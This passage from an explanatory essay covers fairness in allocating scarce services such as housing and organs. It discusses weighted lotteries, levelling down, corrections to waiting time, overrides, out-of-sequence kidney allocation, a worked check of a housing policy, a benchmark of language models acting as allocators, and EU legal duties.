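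Another of their lotteries uses disagreement between models to decide who enters the draw. They trained 11 versions of a model on random halves of the data. Anyone whom all 11 placed in the top quarter got a place. Anyone whom only some placed there entered a draw, and their odds rose with the number of models that did so. When the models were random forests, the draw decided 32% of the places and the share of correct choices fell from 64.3% to 64.1%. When they were decision trees, which disagreed more, the draw decided 74% of the places and the share fell from 62.9% to 61.5%.

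The lotteries made the programme only slightly worse at choosing people at high risk, partly because the predictions were weak. People just above and just below the cut-off had nearly the same chance of long-term unemployment, so swapping them made little difference. With better predictions, a lottery would do more harm to the programme's choices. The test measured only whether the programme chose people at high risk, not whether its help worked.

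The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome that using a weighted lottery can mean knowingly passing over a much stronger claim. Jain and colleagues adapt the objection to two patients who need the same kidney. One has a 99% chance of surviving with it, and the other has a 1% chance. If the lottery is weighted by these chances, the second patient will win one draw in a hundred, and the kidney will then almost certainly be wasted.

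The objection can't rest on the expected number of deaths. Suppose that any patient who doesn't get the kidney dies. Giving it to the stronger candidate saves 0.99 lives on average, and the lottery saves 0.9802. With survival chances of 51% and 49%, which Jain and colleagues treat as a good case for a lottery, the figures are 0.51 and 0.5002. The lottery saves 0.0098 fewer lives on average in both cases. Hooker's point must be that a patient with a 99% chance of survival who loses the lottery has a strong complaint, while one who loses at 51 to 49 has hardly any.

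Jain and colleagues respond by leaving very strong and very weak claims out of the draw, as they did in the Swiss test. This deals with the extreme case but creates new cut-offs. In the example with 1,000 people, the person ranked 375th has a fair chance of a place while the person ranked 376th has none, although their claims may be almost identical. Broome's argument against giving no chance to a slightly weaker claim applies here too. A planner could let the odds fall gradually to zero, but would still have to decide how weak a claim must be to get no chance.

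### How widely to spread a risk

People may not want equal chances for everyone when they share out a harm instead of a benefit. Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, imagine that one of 100 people must suffer a harm. A planner could choose Bob, toss a coin between Bob and Chloe, or draw lots among all 100. The expected harm is the same in all three cases, but choosing Bob seems unfair to him, and the full lottery makes everybody worry.

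Behavioural economists have found that people tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Heidari and colleagues apply this to each person's risk and add up the results. With one widely used formula and a typical setting, a 1% risk feels like 6.7% and a 50% risk like 45%. The perceived total is 1 if Bob is certain to suffer the harm, 0.91 if he and Chloe toss a coin for it, 1.04 if three people share the risk equally and 6.7 if all 100 do. Minimising the perceived total therefore means placing the risk on a few people, none of whom is certain to suffer. For a single benefit in a large population, maximising the total means giving everyone an equal chance.

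The American military draft fits this pattern. Men were once liable from 18 to 26 and didn't know when they might be called up. The government later put 20-year-olds first and reduced the chance of a call-up with each year after that. The army still needed the same number of men, but the risk was concentrated on fewer men at any one time. Heidari and colleagues ran no experiment, though, and other motives could explain the change. They also don't claim that planners should follow people's misperceptions.

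People may disagree about whether an allocation distributes a benefit or a harm. A household applying for housing might see a lottery as a chance to get a place. Household 1, which had the place under the old policy, might see the same lottery as a risk of losing it.

### Levelling down

Some guarantees can be met by making one person worse off and nobody better off. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, and many treat it as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Suppose there is one liver for two patients with identical prospects. If similar people must have similar results ex post, the only way to comply is to throw the liver away. En and colleagues apply their rule ex ante because the ex post version would sometimes mean serving nobody.

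Levelling down can also happen ex ante. One of En and colleagues' examples can be restated with two hospitals, one in the city and one in the country, with 50 beds each. Every patient values a city bed at 1 and a country bed at 0.5. There are two types of patients, with 50 of each. In the city, patients of the first type also need a special machine, and there are only ten.

| | First type's expected benefit | Second type's expected benefit | Total |
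|---|---|---|---|
| Distance includes the need for a machine | 0.6 | 0.9 | 75 |
| Distance ignores the need for a machine | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60 |

Under the second measure, the two types are identical and must do equally well. The shortage of machines keeps the first type at 0.6, so the planner has to bring the second type down to 0.6. In En and colleagues' solution, 15 city beds stay empty while 15 patients of the second type get no bed.

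One response is to choose a guarantee that cannot have this effect. Whether a policy meets a floor or a bounded-loss constraint for Cleo depends only on what Cleo gets, so taking something from Asha and wasting it never helps to meet the constraint. The α-fair functions also avoid the problem, because welfare rises whenever somebody gains and nobody loses. Strict max-min fairness is less reliable because it counts only the worst-off person, so it ranks the two rows in the table equally. A planner can fix this by raising the lowest result first, then the second lowest, and so on, which is how Cao and colleagues define max-min fairness.

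People who value equality for its own sake can also reply that wasting the liver would be better in one respect, because neither patient would do better than the other, but far worse overall, because a patient who could have lived would die. On this view, equality is one reason among several and should never be an absolute constraint. Critics answer that the waste isn't better in any respect, since it isn't better for anybody.

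What looks like levelling down can sometimes help someone. Suppose an agency must keep average results equal for families and single people, and a charity offers extra places for families only. The agency may have to refuse, and some families will then go without while nobody immediately benefits. But refusing might persuade the charity to open the places to everyone. The case for refusing therefore depends on how likely the charity is to do this and what happens to the families in the meantime.

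## Remedies and checks before and during use

Floors and loss limits change what the computer calculates. An agency can also leave the calculation alone and give some people extra priority, let staff depart from the computer's answer, hear appeals, or compensate those who lose out.

### Extra priority

Extra priority works best when a known mistake has put identifiable people too low on a list and somebody can work out by how much. For decades, American laboratories estimated kidney function with an equation that included race and made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were. As a result, many of these patients started building up waiting time later than they should have. In 2023 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets national transplant policy, made hospitals submit corrections to restore the lost time. A study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* linked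 the change to more transplants for Black patients, according to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026). The increase was 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings, but ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* reports that rates have since begun to fall again. One reason may be that restored waiting time does not help patients who never get onto the list.

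Extra priority doesn't create more kidneys, so each patient who moves up the list moves someone else down. That is easy to defend if the others were ahead only because of the error, but harder if the points go to patients whose doctors write the most persuasive letters. A fixed bonus is also a crude remedy for an error that varies from person to person, such as the one caused by the five-year limit in the British liver score.

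### Overrides and appeals

An override is useful when staff know something important that is missing from the computer's data. In *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025), 13 people who shape housing policy in Los Angeles described such cases. The city's database may show only that two clients each have a disability and a chronic illness. One may have a prosthetic leg and asthma, while the other has schizophrenia and serious lung disease and needs far more support. A shared shelter can also be a bad choice for someone who has spent years in jail, because it may bring the experience back.

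The freedom to override the computer can also help people with connections. One interviewee told Johnston and colleagues that when a politician called about a client, staff had to act whatever the client's score. If staff must record a reason for each override, a reviewer can check who benefits and whether the reasons are sound. A reviewer should also worry if staff hardly ever override the computer. Another interviewee warned that hurried caseworkers who don't know a guideline's history may treat a suggestion as a rule.

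An appeal lets the person affected start the review, but it can work only if they know about the decision, can see the facts behind it, and can reach someone with the power to change it in time. None of these conditions held for Sarah Meredith, who learned of her liver score by accident.

Appeals are best at correcting wrong facts. If household 1's records are accurate, it lost the place in service A because household 2 gains more from it. An appeals officer then has no error to correct, because household 1's complaint is with the policy's objective. If the officer gives household 1 the place anyway, household 2 loses it without a hearing. An agency should therefore treat many similar appeals as evidence against the rule. It should also look for the same problem among people who didn't appeal, since clients with capable caseworkers are more likely to appeal.

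### Paying those who lose

Airlines sell more tickets than they have seats because some passengers don't turn up. When too many passengers turned up, American airlines used to choose whom to leave behind. In *An Almost Practical Solution to Airline Overbooking* (1968), the economist Julian Simon proposed asking every passenger to write down, as a sealed bid, the smallest sum they would accept to take the next flight. The airline would pay the lowest bidders and everyone else would fly. Airlines resisted for about ten years. In 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board, then their federal regulator, required them to seek volunteers before turning anyone away, and American and European rules still require this. Airlines usually raise their offer until enough people accept, instead of collecting sealed bids.

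Suppose a flight has three passengers too many, and the airline asks passengers how much they would accept to give up their seats. The three lowest bids are $100, $150 and $200, while a passenger on the way to a funeral wants $5,000. The airline pays the three lowest bidders $450 in all, and by their own judgement they are no worse off. If the airline had chosen at random, it might have bumped the passenger going to the funeral. The auction selects the people who lose least without anyone having to explain their circumstances. It also gives the airline a reason to overbook less, because the airline has to pay for the disruption.

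Paying volunteers to give up their place, as airlines do, would not work for livers or shelter. A later flight is nearly as good as the one a passenger gave up, but a later liver may come after the patient has died. The people with the least money would also make the lowest bids. A family with no savings might accept $200 for a shelter place it badly needs because it has to buy food that day. There is also no obvious source of money for the payments. An airline can use the revenue from its extra tickets, but moving a shelter place lowers another household's risk of homelessness, which brings in no revenue. Das notes that most societies have ruled out markets for organs and homeless services, although Iran allows one for kidneys. American law forbids buying and selling organs for transplant.

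An agency can still compensate people in kind. If it moves household 1 from A to B, it could also help with rent to bring the household's risk down from 0.3 towards 0.2. This makes sense if the help costs less than another place in A.

### Organs offered out of sequence

American organ allocation shows what can go wrong when staff bypass a ranking and nobody records the reasons properly. More than 100,000 people were on the national waiting list in May 2025, according to *Organ Transplantation* (2026), a report by the congressional auditor GAO. For each donated organ, a computer ranks the matching patients, and a local organ procurement organisation should then offer them the organ in that order.

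The organisation sometimes skips ahead, and the usual defence is that this saves organs. *Fixing a Mismatch* describes surgeons who would rather transplant an older kidney locally than let hours pass while distant hospitals decline it, which may leave it unusable. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* reports that more organs have gone unused as skipping has become more common. But this doesn't prove that skipping fails to save organs, since skipping and unused organs would both increase if organisations recovered more hard-to-place organs.

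In 2024, organisations skipped waiting patients for 19% of transplants from deceased donors, about six times the rate a few years earlier (*HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*, Becker's Hospital Review). For kidneys, the figure was 22.6%, or 4,595 transplants (*Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, with comments from Yu, 2026).

*Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) examines whether kidneys allocated out of sequence were really hard to place. It looks at donors who had one kidney go to a patient in the proper order and the other go out of sequence. Two kidneys from the same donor are usually of similar quality, so the placement of one in order suggests that the other could have been placed that way too. In 2020, organisations had typically reached the 393rd place on the list before they first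 skipped anyone. By 2024, they were skipping people from about the 28th place.

The out-of-sequence kidneys travelled a median of 171 nautical miles, compared with 99 for their partners. Recipients of the out-of-sequence kidneys were more likely to have private insurance (29.1% against 23.0%) and to get a transplant before they needed dialysis (17.1% against 10.2%). Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in survival between the two groups of recipients, but that comparison leaves out the patients whom the organisations passed over. The study is less informative about donors whose kidneys both went out of sequence, where a rescue is more plausible. Pairs in which only one kidney went out of sequence accounted for only 38.2% of out-of-sequence transplants by the end of the study.

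The recorded reasons didn't settle the matter. Staff enter a code for each patient they skip, but Yu said a large share of refusal reasons were "Other". OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) notes that organisations had 30 days to enter the codes, and that an offer made by phone might leave no record. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* (Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues, 2026), a study of one Wisconsin hospital, had no standardised data on why the hospital's kidneys were allocated out of sequence.

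The federal government ordered changes on 21 February 2025, and OPTN (2025) responded with a plan for clearer rules and better compliance. That August, the government launched a public dashboard that shows possible out-of-sequence allocations by organisation and date, according to HRSA's *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool*. HRSA's *Sample Allocation Compliance Report* compares each hospital's share of an organisation's out-of-sequence organs with the hospital's share of all that organisation's organs. If a hospital received 10% of all organs but 40% of those allocated out of sequence, an auditor could start by investigating that difference.

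By April 2026 the network had a standard definition of an offer, which requires an electronic record, and criteria for kidneys that need a faster route (OPTN, 2026). Early data showed less skipping since 2025, though parts of the reform were still in development or on hold. The faster route turns a common reason for overriding the list into a written rule, so auditors can concentrate on the remaining cases. But a reform prompted largely by problems with kidney allocation may not suit every organ. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that officials seemed to have overruled the unanimous advice of the network's lung committee, and argued that the problem had largely resolved itself for lungs.

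### Checking a policy before use

An agency can find many losses before they happen by trying a proposed policy on past records. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Name the baseline.
2. Predict how each person's result would change, and look at the spread of changes as well as the total.
3. Describe the people who lose.
4. Change the order and rate of arrivals.
5. Count the people whom the policy never selects.
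6. Compare the target and its time horizon with what really matters.
7. Put bounds on the harm that averages hide.
8. Ask the people affected.

Suppose 100 households ask a city for help each month, and the city has 40 places in supported housing for them. The rest go to a shelter. The city now fills the places in order of application. It is considering waiting until the end of each month and giving the places to the households whose risk of returning to homelessness would fall most, with earlier applicants first within each group.

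| Group | Households | Risk in shelter | Risk in housing | Places now | Places under new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 30 | 40% | 30% | 12 | 0 |
| Single adults, long homeless | 30 | 70% | 40% | 12 | 30 |
| People under 25 | 20 | 50% | 30% | 8 | 10 |
| People over 65 | 20 | 60% | 55% | 8 | 0 |

The baseline is each household's predicted risk in the service it gets now. The new policy would lower expected returns from 48.2 a month to 44.0. Sixty households would stay in the same service. Risk would fall for 20 households, by 30 percentage points for each of 18 single adults and 20 points for each of two young people. It would rise for the other 20, by 10 points for each of 12 families and 5 points for each of eight people over 65.

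Those the policy makes worse off are all families or older people. If the average family has three members and every other household has one, the policy prevents 4.2 *households* a month from returning but only 1.8 *people*. The city has to decide whether to count households or people.

Next, the city varies the number of single adults who apply each month. In a cold month with 45 single adults, single adults take every place. In a quiet month with 15, all 20 young people get places and so do five families. In an ordinary month, the first ten young people to apply get places and the other ten don't. Drawing lots among the 20 would remove the advantage of applying early in the month, but not the advantage of applying in a quiet month. Over a year with three cold months, three quiet ones and six ordinary ones, 15 of 360 families and none of the 240 older people would get places.

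The city has been counting a household as a success if it doesn't ask for help again within two years. Suppose hospital and death records show that many older people in the shelter stopped asking because they had died or gone into long-term care. With those results counted as failures, an older person's risk of a bad result is 85% in the shelter and 60% in housing. Losing a housing place therefore raises that risk by 25 percentage points instead of 5. If nothing changes for the other groups, the proposed policy prevents 2.6 bad results a month instead of 4.2. Where records go back far enough, the city should also check results after five or ten years.

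With a new target, the city has to return to the second step. Giving 30 places to single adults and 10 to older people now produces the best total, preventing 3.1 bad results a month compared with the present policy, but it would leave young people with no places. If the city forbids any loss above 10 points, only families can lose places. Twelve places then move from families to single adults, and the policy prevents 2.4 bad results a month.

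This plan may still cause some harm that averages don't show. Of the 12 families who lose a place, between one and five would do badly only because of the move. Of the 12 single adults who gain one, up to three or four might have done better in the shelter. The city can't tell which families and adults these are, but it can offer all 12 families help with rent and let any of the single adults change their mind.

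Finally, the city talks to the people affected. Families may explain that the shelter separates fathers from their children, which isn't in the records. If a third of the single adults would refuse housing because it doesn't allow dogs, the city should probably change the rule about dogs before it changes the ranking.

### Whether a policy suits the institution

Institutions usually have their own ideas about who should come first. Das gives the example of battlefield medicine, where medics pass over soldiers who will recover anyway or cannot be saved, and treat the rest. This comes close to maximising the total gain, but it may be unacceptable to a housing office whose staff and clients expect the most vulnerable to come first.

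But an institution's existing ideas can also be bad. In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle decided who would receive dialysis, relying heavily on its members' views of each patient's social worth, especially economic status. Das warns that a computer may learn such prejudices if it learns priorities from people. Das also points out that decisions that look fair within each institution can still leave the same group worse off overall. When an agency describes the people who lose out under a policy, it should therefore ask what has happened to them at other institutions.

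Researchers have seldom made such checks. Only three of the 75 papers that Esnaashari and colleagues reviewed tested their systems for bias. Among the reviewed papers that gave before-and-after figures, the average claimed reduction in waiting times was 49%. In *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research*, Moon and Guha (2024) found that nine of 57 papers examined fairness or bias, and that models for allocating services relied on simulated data and on assumptions too unrealistic to be useful in practice.

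A policy based on real records may still not work in a new place. Rahmattalabi, Vayanos and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data*, developed one from the records of homeless young people in 16 American communities. They estimated that 75% would leave homelessness for good under their policy, compared with 63% under the scoring rule that many communities say they follow, 66% if everyone simply queued, and 73% under the decisions staff in those communities had actually made. The new policy therefore looks far better than the written rule but only slightly better than real practice, which is the baseline that matters to a community considering it.

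Rahmattalabi and colleagues acknowledge several reasons for caution. Their 16 communities may not resemble others. They assumed each type of housing was the same everywhere, although some programmes also treat drug use. Staff may have chosen services using unrecorded facts, which would distort the estimates. Housing places also can't move from one area to another. The researchers had to drop 4,713 of the original 10,922 young people because their results were unknown or still pending. A new community would need to repeat the estimates with its own records and try the policy on a small scale first.

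Those records may not be good enough. Johnston and colleagues showed 13 interviewees the Los Angeles queueing policy, which assigns a value to each kind of housing. By the end, all but one saw some benefit in using such a tool, provided that people made the final decision. But they called the city's data "horrible" and "messy", and one said that staff record a client as housed and rarely find out what happened afterwards. Some thought that caseworkers exaggerated clients' answers to raise their scores. Johnston and colleagues recommend following clients for more than two years and checking how often staff depart from the computer's suggestions, because nobody yet knows how well the policy would work when staff override it.

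The interviewees also disagreed about what the policy should achieve. Some preferred equal rates of housing across racial groups, and others doubted that every client needed the same kind of housing. They also had mixed views on telling people their place in the queue. One said they would want to know if they were a client, while another feared that people would give up on the system if they learned the wait was ten years. Only two of the 13 had been homeless, so an agency would still have to ask its clients for their views.

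### Language models as allocators

An agency could also ask a large language model to choose the recipients directly. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how 20 such models would choose. Each model assigned questions and maths problems, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of differing ability. Each task represented a chance to work, so recipients with more tasks counted as better off. Giving most tasks to the most able recipients produced more correct answers for the cost, but left the others with little.

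Shi and colleagues measured equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one recipient has everything. They measured productivity as correct answers divided by cost, and multiplied the two for an overall score. They also tried some simple rules:

| Allocator | Equality | Productivity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
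| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| One of the most productive recipients | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models favoured productivity over equality. All 20 shared tasks less equally than random choice did, but they were also far less productive than the simple rule in the last row. Two of the simple rules beat every model on the overall score, and random choice beat 15 of the 20. One reason may be that some models gave more weight to recipients' initial ratings than to their actual results.

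The models' choices also depended on their instructions. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. When they promised ten of the models rewards for sharing equally, or threatened penalties for inequality, equality rose by 0.08 on average and productivity usually fell. Whoever writes the instructions could therefore change who gets help without openly changing the policy.

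These results cover models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Dividing maths problems among computer programs is also very different from giving people housing. Still, an agency that wants to use a language model would be wise to use it only to gather and check the facts of a case, and to use a written rule to make the choice. If the model does make the choice, the agency should repeat its tests with the same people and several versions of the instructions.

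### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act treats some allocation systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care, and those that rank emergency patients. Article 27 requires a public body or a private provider of public services to assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The assessment must cover how the organisation will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them and who will oversee it. The organisation must also plan what to do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

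These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as deciding on benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

European data protection law already requires an organisation to assess the risks before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to endanger people's rights. The law also restricts decisions made by a computer alone that seriously affect someone, and it generally lets that person ask for human review and contest the result. In Great Britain, public bodies must also consider how their policies affect people of different ages, sexes and races, and other protected groups.

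None of these laws requires an agency to calculate how much each person stands to lose, so an agency could describe the affected groups correctly and never discover that 12 families a month would lose their places. The AI Act may not cover a simple points table that officials wrote by hand, although such a table can pass over the same people as consistently as a policy learned from data.
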